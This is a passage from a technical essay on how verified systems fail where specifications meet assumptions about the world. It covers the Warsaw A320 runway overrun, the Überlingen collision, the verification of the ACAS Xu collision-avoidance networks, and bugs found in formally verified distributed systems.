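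Under the load condition, the spoilers could not rise until the wings had already lost much of the lift that the spoilers were meant to remove. The aircraft weighed about 58,900 kilograms, and its two shock absorbers had to carry at least 12,600 kilograms between them, or 21 percent of the weight. The condition could not be met while the wings held up more than 79 percent. The wheel-speed condition could allow the spoilers to rise without that load, because wheels normally spin up soon after they touch the runway.

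### From the approach to the embankment

A cold front was crossing the airport as the aircraft approached. The tower twice reported a wind of 25 kilometers per hour from 160 degrees. The runway's heading was 113 degrees, so a pilot who relied on the tower would have expected a crosswind from the right and a headwind of 25 × cos 47°, or about 17 kilometers per hour (9 knots). But flight recorder data show a tailwind of 25 knots during the approach and 18 knots at touchdown, both above the A320's limit of 10 knots.

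The tower had also passed on a warning of windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can reduce an aircraft's airspeed. The crew therefore aimed to fly 20 knots faster than the recommended 130, as Lufthansa's manual allowed if the runway was long enough. At 50 feet, the aircraft was flying at 159 knots through the air and 172 over the ground. The high airspeed gave the wings extra lift, and the tailwind added to the speed the brakes would have to remove.

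| Time | Distance along the runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:46 | 595 m | 170 knots | Pilot moves the throttles to idle, 6 feet up |
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main gear touches, with the aircraft banked 3° to the right |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose gear touches |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Crew selects full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Sensors register the left main gear on the ground |
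| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers reach their full angle |
| about 15:34:01 | 1,830 m | 136 knots | Wheel brakes begin to work |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Engines reach full reverse thrust |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |
| 15:34:22 | 2,890 m | 58 knots | Aircraft hits the embankment |

The pilot had banked to counter the crosswind, and the right wheels came down hard enough to compress their shock absorber. According to the commission, the bounce gave the crew the false impression that both main gears were on the runway. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, found that they did not work and asked the instructor for help. Effective wheel braking began 13 seconds after touchdown, according to the synopsis *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, which agrees with the commission's timing.

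The left wheels may have been touching the runway lightly for some of the nine seconds. Touchdown is recorded when a switch closes as the shock absorber compresses, so light contact might not have been recorded. By 15:33:51 the nose wheel was down and the aircraft was banked less than one degree.

If the left wheels were touching the runway, the wheel-speed condition should have released the spoilers, because a wheel rolling freely at a ground speed of 164 knots turns at more than twice the threshold. The spoilers stayed down, so if the logic worked as described, the wheels on at least one side were turning at 72 knots or less. Either the left wheels had too little contact to spin up, or they were aquaplaning, meaning that a layer of water lifted the tires and they lost their grip. The commission thought aquaplaning had probably affected the aircraft from the beginning of its run, citing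 water up to several millimeters deep, the high speed, and heavy wear on three of the four main tires.

Aquaplaning was worst near the end of the runway, where the surface changed from asphalt to concrete. The wheels locked there and slid on a cushion of steam, and deceleration fell by about 30 percent over the last 180 meters. The pilot saw the embankment and steered right. The nose swung round, but the aircraft kept sliding in the same direction and hit the embankment. The impact killed the instructor, broke the fuel tanks and started a fire. All but one of the 64 passengers escaped. That passenger, probably too badly injured to leave the seat, died of carbon monoxide poisoning.

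Without the nine-second delay, the aircraft would probably have stopped on the runway, but with little room to spare. The commission put the average deceleration at about 2.1 meters per second squared. An aircraft slowing at that rate from 170 knots, or 87.5 meters per second, needs 87.5² / (2 × 2.1), or about 1,820 meters, to stop. This one had 2,030 meters left when its right wheels touched. The slippery concrete would have used up part of the 210-meter difference.

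The point of touchdown mattered just as much. The intended glide path met the runway 350 meters from its start, but the right wheels touched down 420 meters beyond that. The commission estimated that the aircraft needed about 310 more meters to stop. If it had touched down where the glide path met the runway, it would probably have stopped on the runway, even with the same delays.

### Jackson's reverse-thrust example

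Michael Jackson, whose work with Pamela Zave supplied the formula S, D ⊢ R, used the A320's braking logic as an example in a 1995 book. The example concerns reverse thrust and reduces the logic to a single signal, the electrical pulses that a sensor sends as a wheel turns. The symbol ⇔ means "if and only if".

- R: reverse thrust is available ⇔ the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- D₁: the sensor sends pulses ⇔ the wheels are turning.
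- D₂: the wheels are turning ⇔ the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is available ⇔ the sensor sends pulses.

To derive R from S, we use D₁ to replace "the sensor sends pulses" with "the wheels are turning", then use D₂ to replace that with "the aircraft is moving on the runway".

The argument is valid, but it needs both assumptions. Three situations show what happens when one is false:

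| | In flight | Landing on a dry runway | Sliding on water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving on the runway? | no | yes | yes |
| Wheels turning? | no | yes | **no** |
| Pulses? | no | yes | no |
| Reverse thrust available? | no | yes | no |
| S | true | true | **true** |
| D₁ | true | true | true |
| D₂ | true | true | **false** |
| R | true | true | **false** |

Water makes D₂ false, and R fails too, but S is true in all three columns. Even if Airbus had proved that the program satisfied S for every possible sequence of pulses, the accident would not have contradicted the proof, because S contains nothing about runways or water.

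van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, picks out D₂ as the faulty assumption, and says only that the accident "might have resulted" from it. The caution is right, because the A320's real reversers did not depend on wheel speed at all. They waited for load on both shock absorbers, so the assumption behind them was closer to this:

- D₃: both main shock absorbers carry at least 6,300 kilograms ⇔ the aircraft is on the runway.

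Excess speed and a light, banked touchdown made D₃ false for nine seconds, and could have done so on a dry runway. Water on the runway affects the wheel-speed assumption, which mattered for the spoilers and wheel brakes. Jackson's example simplifies the accident, but its lesson also applies to the aircraft's real logic, because the sensors and computers could satisfy their specification while an assumption about the world was false.

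D₃ is an "if and only if" statement, so it contains two claims. The first is that the shock absorbers carry the load only when the aircraft is on the runway, which prevents reverse thrust in flight. The second is that they carry the load whenever the aircraft is on the runway, which lets the pilots stop. Only the second claim was false at Warsaw. A designer who worries mostly about reverse thrust in the air will tend to choose a demanding condition, such as a heavy load on both sides, but raising the threshold makes late detection more likely.

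*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) includes the landing gear and the airport runways in the environment of an avionics system. Jackson warns that a general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. "The wheels turn when the aircraft moves on the runway" is true on nearly every landing, so the assumption is easy to overlook.

### What the commission blamed and what it wanted changed

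The commission attributed the accident to the crew's incorrect decisions and actions. It added that design features of the aircraft had limited the use of the brakes, and that the operations manual contained too little information about how extra speed lengthens a landing.

The crew's instruments showed the tailwind, both in the wind display and in the large gap between airspeed and ground speed, and the crew talked about the wind changing. They had switched off the weather radar once they could see the airport, although the crew of the aircraft ahead had seen the front on theirs. The instructor did not warn the pilot that the tailwind was over the limit. The commission suspected that having two captains in the cockpit had weakened their cooperation, because the instructor gave the pilot he was checking too much independence. It held that abandoning the landing to try again would have been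 justified and was still possible.

The commission discussed weather information in its findings but not in its statement of causes. The airport's recorded broadcast gave averaged winds and forecast no significant change for two hours. Wind data from the meteorological office reached the tower late. Poland had published a notice that its weather service deviated from international standards in some respects, so pilots could in principle have known of its limits.

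The manuals were also at fault. Lufthansa's allowed up to 20 extra knots in windshear, while Airbus's allowed 15. Lufthansa's manual warned that excessive touchdown speed could lengthen the landing run by about 25 percent, but its tables, which gave corrections for less important factors such as icing, gave no way to calculate the distance for an approach at the higher speed.

The commission recommended that Lufthansa add the missing corrections. It asked Airbus to study whether pilots could use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the sensors, and whether the reversers could deliver more power. It also asked Poland to improve its weather reporting and to describe the embankment in its published airport information. The report does not record any change already made to the aircraft.

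An emergency override would probably have helped at Warsaw, where the pilots wanted to brake and were right that they had landed. But it would have replaced an assumption about shock absorbers with the assumption that pilots never select reverse thrust in the air. The braking systems could also have used more signals, such as the reading from the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground. The altimeter read zero throughout the nine seconds, apart from a reading of 2 feet at 15:33:53, but using it would have required assumptions about its accuracy near the ground.

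### Whether the braking logic failed

As far as the evidence shows, the logic did not fail by the definition used here. The spoilers and reversers stayed locked while the left shock absorber was not compressed, and began to operate once it was. Sommerville's textbook states that the inquiry showed the software had operated according to its specification, with no errors in the control system. That is a reasonable reading, but stronger than the commission's own wording. The commission found the aircraft serviceable, described the logic and criticized the design. It did not report checking the program against Airbus's specification. The wheel-brake logic is harder to judge because there are two versions of its condition.

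The accident still involved a component failure, because a human role counts as a component and the crew exceeded the 10-knot tailwind limit in their specification. Their extra speed is a less clear case, because the manual allowed most of it. At 50 feet the aircraft was nearly 29 knots above the recommended speed, more than either manual permitted, but it was flying through gusts and shifting winds. The worn tires are not clearly a failure either, since the commission did not report that they were worn beyond any limit.

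The Warsaw accident involved both the crew's decision to land and the braking logic. A crew that kept to the tailwind limit would have gone around, and the logic would probably not have mattered that evening. But the same logic could have delayed the brakes for a crew that broke no rule, if they landed lightly, one main landing gear first, on a wet runway with the wind within limits.

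## Aircraft collision avoidance: the Überlingen collision (2002) and the ACAS Xu neural networks

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft at 34,890 feet, near the German town of Überlingen on Lake Constance. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, 69 of them on the Tupolev. Both aircraft carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works independently of air traffic control, picking up signals from other aircraft and advising pilots to climb or descend.

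*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision. The Zurich controller responsible for both aircraft noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. At 21:34:56 the Boeing's TCAS advised its crew to descend, and they began to do so about two seconds later. The Tupolev's TCAS advised its crew to climb. One crew member pointed this out, another answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. TCAS displayed its advisories only in the cockpits, so the controller could not see the contradiction. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision at 21:35:32.

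One controller was working alone at the control center while a colleague rested. The BFU found that management had tolerated this practice for years. Because of maintenance, the radar was running in a fallback mode without its usual visual conflict warning, and the main telephone lines to neighboring centers were out of service. The controller, who was also handling another airliner, told the Tupolev crew that the Boeing was at their 2 o'clock when it was at about 10 o'clock, Flight International reported.

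Components did fail at Überlingen. The controller's job was to keep aircraft apart, but he told the Tupolev to descend when the required separation could no longer be ensured. The Tupolev's crew are harder to judge. The BFU listed their descent against the TCAS advisory as an immediate cause, but also found the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, ambiguity in the international regulations had led national regulators and equipment manufacturers to interpret them differently. The crew's specification did not settle whether to obey the controller or TCAS.

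The two advisories would have worked together if both crews had followed them. TCAS depended on the domain assumption that crews would follow its advisories, and engineers working on its successor make the same assumption.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The planned successor is ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), a family of systems. ACAS Xa, for aircraft with pilots on board, advises climbs and descents. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns.

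Engineers computed the rules of ACAS X instead of writing them by hand. They modeled an encounter as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each way the encounter might develop after each advisory and assigns penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then calculated a score for every advisory in every situation and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation in the table and selects the advisory with the best score.

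The table's size is a problem. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and the horizontal part still exceeds 2 gigabytes after engineers thinned it out by a factor of about 180. The paper gives the memory of a current flight management computer as 512 megabytes. Engineers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table, first a single network and later an array of 45 smaller ones, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

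Each of the 45 networks takes five numbers as input. The "ownship" is the aircraft carrying the system, and the "intruder" is the other aircraft.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance between the aircraft | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, measured counterclockwise from the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's | −π to π radians |
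| v_own | Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

The previous advisory and τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network runs. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the designers chose nine values of τ between 0 and 100 seconds, so there are 45 networks. Each network outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

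The networks are tiny by current standards. Each has six hidden layers of 50 nodes and a total of 13,305 weights and biases, with 300 in the first layer, 2,550 in each of the next five and 255 in the output layer. Together, the 45 networks have about 599,000 weights and biases, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

These networks were an early prototype, not the ACAS Xu of the published aviation standards, whose tables cover far more situations. The results below describe bad advice from the prototype, but they do not show that any aircraft in service has received it.

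### What Reluplex proved

Certifiers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such testing may be reasonable for a lookup table, but a network accepts any real numbers in its range, and no number of simulations can rule out a bad output between the tested points. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to prove properties that hold for every input in a region.

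Each hidden node computes a weighted sum b of the values in the previous layer, then outputs b if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This function, f = max(0, b), is known as a ReLU. The rest of the network consists of linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm, handles well. Reluplex extends simplex to handle ReLUs too. To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If no such input exists, the property holds.

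A small network from the paper illustrates the search. It has one input x, two hidden nodes with b₁ = x and b₂ = −x, and the output y = f₁ + f₂. Suppose we ask whether an x between 0 and 1 can give a y between 0.5 and 1.

1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0. The output is too low, so it raises y to 0.5.
2. Since y = f₁ + f₂, it sets f₁ to 0.5.
3. Now f₁ is 0.5 although b₁ is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule. Reluplex tolerates this for a moment, then repairs it by raising b₁ to 0.5.
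4. Since b₁ = x, the input becomes 0.5, and b₂ becomes −0.5. The second node correctly outputs 0, so the search has found an answer, x = 0.5.

When repairs to the same node keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the node switched on and one with it off. With 300 nodes there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. In practice, splitting on about 10 percent of the nodes was often enough to determine the states of the rest.

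Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Each applied to between one and 45 of the networks.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Held on 41, no answer in time on 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | Violated on 35, held on 1 |
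| 3 and 4. Intruder close and directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The right advisory in one particular region | 1 each | Held |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": repeat it or give "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

Of the ten properties, six held on every network tested, one held on most, two had violations and one remained unresolved, so Christensen and colleagues overstate the results when they describe all ten as proved.

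The violation of property 8 was a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain it. The violation of property 2 exposed a poor specification. The researchers found that the networks have a strong bias toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and decided that this was acceptable. People who understood the system had to decide whether to correct the network or the specification.

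The proofs themselves also have a small gap. Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, and according to the paper, its checks on rounding errors increase confidence in the result but do not guarantee that it is correct.

### Two proved properties and the collisions they allow

Let f_a(x) be the score that a network gives to advisory a for the input x = (ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int). Property 3 says that if the intruder is directly ahead and coming toward the ownship, the network will not advise "clear of conflict" (COC):

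- If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then **f_COC(x) > min_a f_a(x)**.

Property 5 says that if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network will advise a strong right turn (SR). It applies to the network for τ = 0 and a previous advisory of "clear of conflict":

- If 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400 and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400, then **f_SR(x) = min_a f_a(x)**.

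Both are open-loop properties. They relate one input to one output without modelling how the aircraft then move, so they leave out much of what happens in an encounter.

In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 980 + 960 = 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than 0.93 seconds. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees, or 0.052 radians, per second, so in that time it moves the ownship sideways by about ½ × 980 × 0.052 × 0.93², or 22 feet. Two aircraft at the same height are in a near mid-air collision when they come within 500 feet of each other. The aircraft in property 3 are less than 200 feet from an exactly head-on course, so if they are at the same height, a near collision will follow whatever the network advises. In property 5, τ = 0 and the aircraft are at most 400 feet apart, so they are already in a near collision.

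The proofs are useful because a network that advised "clear of conflict" in those situations would be plainly defective, but they have very little to do with whether aircraft collide. The region in property 3 is about one forty-millionth, by volume, of the inputs a network accepts. Volume is a crude measure, since some situations matter much more than others, but all ten properties together still leave most of an ordinary encounter uncovered. Katz and colleagues did not claim otherwise, and suggested combining their method with work on the motion of the aircraft to verify that following the advice avoids collisions.

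That would be a closed-loop property. Write N for the networks, F for the rule that moves both aircraft forward by one second, and sₖ for the situation after k seconds, including τ. Then the two kinds of statement look like this:

- Open loop: for every input x in some region, N(x) satisfies a given condition.
- Closed loop: for every starting situation s₀, if aₖ = N(sₖ, aₖ₋₁) and sₖ₊₁ = F(sₖ, aₖ) for every k, then no sₖ is a near collision.

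F does not appear in the first statement. In S, D ⊢ R, the proved properties are part of the specification S, the motion rule F belongs to the domain assumptions D, and the absence of near collisions is the requirement R. In the second statement, each advisory also affects the next decision, so a poor turn early on can lead to situations for which nobody thought to write a property.

### Searching backwards from the collision

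Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the closed-loop property for all 45 networks and their full range of speeds, but could not because the property is false.

Bak and Tran started from the near collisions and worked backward to find which approaches could have produced them, rather than following every possible approach forward from every direction. They fixed the intruder at the origin, flying east, and considered every position of the ownship within 500 feet. They divided the positions into 4 squares, the speeds into bands 100 feet per second wide (11 for the ownship, 12 for the intruder) and the ownship's heading into 240 steps of 1.5 degrees. They also considered 5 previous advisories and 2 vertical cases, in which the aircraft are either at the same height or closing the vertical gap. This gives 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 ×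 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 pieces, which together cover every near collision.

For each piece, the program goes back one second. While the turn rate is fixed, the motion follows linear equations, so the program can calculate the earlier positions exactly. It then finds the positions in which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the collision. To do this, the method uses state quantization, which rounds each situation to the nearest point on a grid before passing it to the network. Every situation in a grid cell then gets the same advisory, so the program only needs to run the network once per cell. It drops the cells with a different advisory, keeps the others and goes back another second.

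If the search for a piece runs out of earlier situations, nothing can lead to that near collision. If it reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a near collision. Since that path belongs to the rounded system, Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks without rounding. If the near collision happens again, they have found a fault in the original system. If it does not, they halve the grid spacing and repeat the search. A proof of safety by this method therefore covers only the rounded system.

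The assumptions make the networks' task easier. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship keeps its speed and carries out every advisory exactly and immediately. One crew at Überlingen did not follow its advisory, and real systems also have to cope with delay, noise and intruders that maneuver. A safe system should at least be safe in this easier case, so a collision here is stronger evidence against the networks than one under realistic conditions would be.

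The program usually found an unsafe path within a minute. The paper describes four in detail. The last column below shows how close the aircraft would have come if the ownship had ignored the system and flown straight on. It comes from a separate calculation using the paper's starting positions and speeds.

| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Duration | Closest approach without any turn |
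|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn as soon as the intruder is in range | 140 ft/s (83 knots) | 1,113 ft/s (660 knots) | 58 s | about 490 feet |
| Fast intruder from behind | 114 ft/s (68 knots) | 1,100 ft/s (652 knots) | 61 s | about 4,300 feet |
| Fast ownship, vertical gap closing | 964 ft/s (571 knots) | 1,198 ft/s (710 knots) | 75 s | about 4,700 feet, at different heights |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s (66 knots) | 390 ft/s (231 knots) | 159 s | about 75 feet |

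In the second encounter, the system caused the near collision. The ownship had already cleared the path of the intruder coming up behind it. The networks output "clear of conflict" for seven seconds, then advised a weak right turn when the aircraft were 54,540 feet apart and kept the ownship turning until it was back in the intruder's path. The aircraft ended up 254 feet apart. Bak and Tran use this case to criticize the usual measure of such systems, which compares the number of near collisions in simulations with and without the system. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

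The calculation suggests that the encounter with the fast ownship was also of this kind. If both aircraft had flown straight, they would have passed each other after 39 seconds, at different heights, and would have been more than 50,000 feet apart by the time their heights matched. The right turn kept the ownship near the intruder instead. This is the weakest of the four cases. The final distance was 498.5 feet, barely inside the limit of 500. Katz and colleagues also give one of the nine values of τ as 40 seconds, while Bak and Tran give it as 50. The difference affects which network runs when the vertical gap is closing, but not the other three encounters, which take place at one height.

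The first encounter began on a course for a near collision. The networks turned the ownship right, away from the intruder, which was eight times as fast and caught up with it. By the same simplified rules of motion, a strong left turn for 30 seconds from the first advisory, followed by straight flight, would have taken the ownship behind the intruder with more than 5,000 feet to spare. This casts doubt on Bak and Tran's suggestion that the system might need a longer range because it advised a turn as soon as it could and the ownship was too slow to escape.

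Three of the four intruders fly at more than 650 knots, well above an airliner's cruising speed of 450 to 500 knots. The networks' stated range includes such speeds, so these are real violations, though such traffic is unusual. The slow-intruder case is more worrying in practice, because a small drone could easily meet an aircraft flying at 231 knots. In that case, the advisory jumped from weak left to strong right shortly before the near collision, as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers mean straight behind, so the encounter had hardly changed, but the network's input had jumped from one end of its range to the other.

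Simulation would probably have missed the more extreme encounters. For flight at one height, Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters and found about 17 near collisions per batch, or roughly one in 88,000. When the vertical gap was closing, they found an average of 0.07 per batch. The ownship's highest speed in any of these near collisions was 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a near collision with the ownship flying at 964.

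The search also proved the rounded system safe when the ownship flew at 1,000 feet per second or more, which took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. That speed is about 590 knots, faster than sound at an airliner's cruising height, so the result is of little use for a drone. At more relevant speeds, with the ownship fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the prototype networks safe in about a minute. An earlier study had used 227 hours of processor time to verify a simpler system at the same speeds.

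### Whether the fault lay in the networks or the table

The paper's experiments show that the compressed system is unsafe, but they do not establish the title's claim that the neural network compression made it unsafe. Bak and Tran did not run the four encounters on the original table, which might have given the same bad advice.

Some evidence points to the networks. Checking Property 8 had already exposed one that disagreed with the table. The jump at 180 degrees also looks like a compression problem, because a table can store the same entry for both ends of the range, while a network has to learn that two very different numbers represent the same angle.

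Other evidence also casts doubt on the table. The method that produced it weighs penalties for collisions against penalties for alerts, averaged over the encounters in its model. It does not forbid collisions, so the best table by that measure may still lead to one in a rare situation. The evidence about the vertical version is more direct. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reports that earlier work showed the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe. That does not establish whether the table of turning advice is unsafe, but replaying the four encounters with the table in place of the networks would help to find out.

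Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, remove the first possibility by design with what they call a Safety Net. They run the network on every point of the table's grid, note where its advice differs from the table's, and store the correct entries for just those points in a small extra table. In flight, the system checks the extra table first and uses the network only if the situation is not there. A bad network still works but needs a larger extra table. In their best designs, the networks matched the original table on at least 97 percent of the points. Replacing that table with a network and an extra table shrank the horizontal system almost a thousandfold and the vertical one more than tenfold.

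They describe the result as 100 percent correct, but that means only that it agrees with the table. If the table sends a slow drone into the path of a fast jet, the Safety Net will reproduce that advice. The guarantee also covers only the grid points, not the situations between them. Christensen's team worked with simplified open-source versions of the standards, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents, and fixed both aircraft at 200 feet per second in the horizontal case. The tables for the full standards are up to ten thousand times larger. Within those limits, the method solves the verification problem about as completely as possible, but it does not check whether the table itself is valid.

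### Joining a network proof to a model of flight

An open-loop proof can establish safety if it proves a property chosen for that purpose. Teuber and colleagues found a systematic way to choose one. They start with a control envelope, a set of rules that permits several actions in each situation and forbids the rest. In their simplest example, one car follows another. The rules always allow full braking, and allow any other acceleration only if the distance and relative speed satisfy a formula. Using differential dynamic logic, a system for proving statements about programs that interact with physical motion, people can prove that any controller that follows these rules will never let its car hit the one in front, however long the drive.

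The network then has to stay within the envelope. Let I(x) mean that x is one of the situations the proof covers, and E(x, a) that the rules permit action a in situation x. The condition on the network N is:

- For every x, if I(x), then E(x, N(x)).

This is an open-loop property, with one input and one output, and a program similar to Reluplex can check it. But the proof about motion has already shown that staying within E is enough. In the notation used for Warsaw and the Mars lander, D and S together now imply R, and both this implication and the network's conformity to S have been proved. Property 3 had no argument linking it to R.

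Teuber and colleagues applied the method to the VCAS networks, which advise pilots to climb or descend, and not to the 45 turning networks. An envelope for this problem already existed. They assumed an intruder in level flight and between 6 and 40 seconds until the near collision. The result depended on the previous advisory:

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
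| Do not climb | Safe | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 |

In one of the unsafe situations, the network had advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute and then reversed to a descent at the same rate. The near collision came six seconds later, and a different advisory would have avoided it.

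The two safe results hold without any time limit, which is the main advance over analyses that follow an encounter for only a few seconds. They assume that the model of flight is accurate and that pilots comply, and they leave out cases where the network advises "clear of conflict". When the team let the intruder climb or descend, they found unsafe advice after "do not climb" and "do not descend" as well. Where the proof fails, the method lists every unsafe region, and engineers can use the list to retrain a network or decide where a backup should take over.

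The open-loop properties have become a standard exercise for new verification programs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends Reluplex to networks for images, cites its success on the ACAS Xu networks as a sign of its potential for real-world use. That is fair as a claim about the size of network it can handle. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) tests its method on property 2, but describes an output as unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the *lowest* score. Katz and colleagues' property 2 forbids it from having the highest. If the inputs are the original ones, with a distant and much slower intruder, the newer version marks as unsafe the advice that the aircraft should get. This may be just a slip in the description, and it makes no difference to a comparison of running times, but it suggests that a property can easily lose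 its connection to aircraft once it becomes a benchmark.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) checks whether test data cover the full range of inputs that HCAS and VCAS will meet, but for simplicity it leaves out one input, the previous advisory. Each decision affects the next through that input, and in Teuber's results the previous advisory distinguishes the two safe cases from the six unsafe ones.

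## Formally verified programs that broke where they met unverified code

The ACAS Xu networks could satisfy every property proved about them and still steer an aircraft into a near collision, because the proofs left out the motion of the aircraft. Proofs about ordinary programs often cover much more, sometimes a program's results for every possible input. But a verified program relies on other code to run it, read from a network and write to a disk, and developers have rarely proved anything about that code. Most of the faults researchers have found around verified programs were there.

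### What a proof takes on trust

Developers write the proof about a program by hand or use a tool that searches for one, and a proof checker examines every step. Engineers call everything the result depends on but the proof does not cover the trusted computing base. It usually includes these parts:

| Trusted part | What has to be true of it |
|---|---|
| Specification | It describes what users need |
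| Proof tool | It accepts only valid proofs, and the tools around it report its verdict correctly |
| Compiler, and any translator between languages | The running program behaves like the one in the proof |
| Connecting code | It moves data between the program and the network or disk in the way the proof assumes |
| Operating system and libraries | They behave as the proof assumes, even when something goes wrong |
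| Hardware | The processor carries out instructions as its manual describes |

In the formula C, P ⊢ S, the last four rows belong to C, the assumptions about the computer that runs the program P.

*Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), a paper on programs that operate hardware, lists these assumptions unusually clearly. Its proofs about the compiler assume that the theorem prover is correct, that the processor matches the official Arm description, and that the linker, an unverified tool that joins the compiled driver to other code, works correctly. The researchers also proved properties of the driver's source code, but no theorem yet connects those proofs to the compiler proofs.

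### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives if one crashes. The servers keep the copies consistent by following a set of rules called a protocol, and such protocols are notoriously hard to program correctly.

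The team read the code and specifications, guessed where an assumption might be wrong, and tested the guesses. They also wrote a fuzzer, a program that feeds in unusual conditions automatically. Theirs duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and returned false errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 in all:

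| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A check in a sample client program could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Connecting code: communication | 5 | A server applied the same update twice |
| Connecting code: disk | 3 | A server cut off its old backup before the new one was safely written |
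| Connecting code: size and memory limits | 3 | A message too big for the receiver's buffer crashed it |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code, which the researchers call the shim layer, made servers crash or hang. Course slides from the University of Washington in 2016 openly describe Verdi's as a "thin, unverified shim" and list it as trusted.

The duplicated update occurred in Chapar, which promises causal consistency: a client that sees the effect of an event must also be able to see its cause. In the researchers' test, one client stores "NA" under the name *key* and then replaces it with "Request". A second client reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under *key-effect*. The servers pass each change on to one another, and the third client's server receives them like this:

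| Update arriving | *key* | *key-effect* |
|---|---|---|
| *key* = "NA" | NA | (empty) |
| *key* = "Request" | Request | (empty) |
| *key-effect* = "Reply" | Request | Reply |
| *key* = "NA", the first packet again | **NA** | Reply |

Before applying an update, the server checks that it has applied every earlier update the new one depends on. The first update depends on nothing, so a duplicate of it passes the check and overwrites "Request". The third client then reads "Reply" and "NA", so it sees the reply but not the request.

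Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its code sent updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. The theorem was still correct, because it guaranteed consistency only on a reliable network.

A bug in Verdi let a client hide a second command inside the first. The unverified code connecting clients to the server separated commands with a line break but did not check whether a client's text contained one. Researchers requested a value under a name that included a line break and another request, and the server answered both. The client expected one answer per request, so the extra answer stayed in the queue and every later request received the answer to the one before it.

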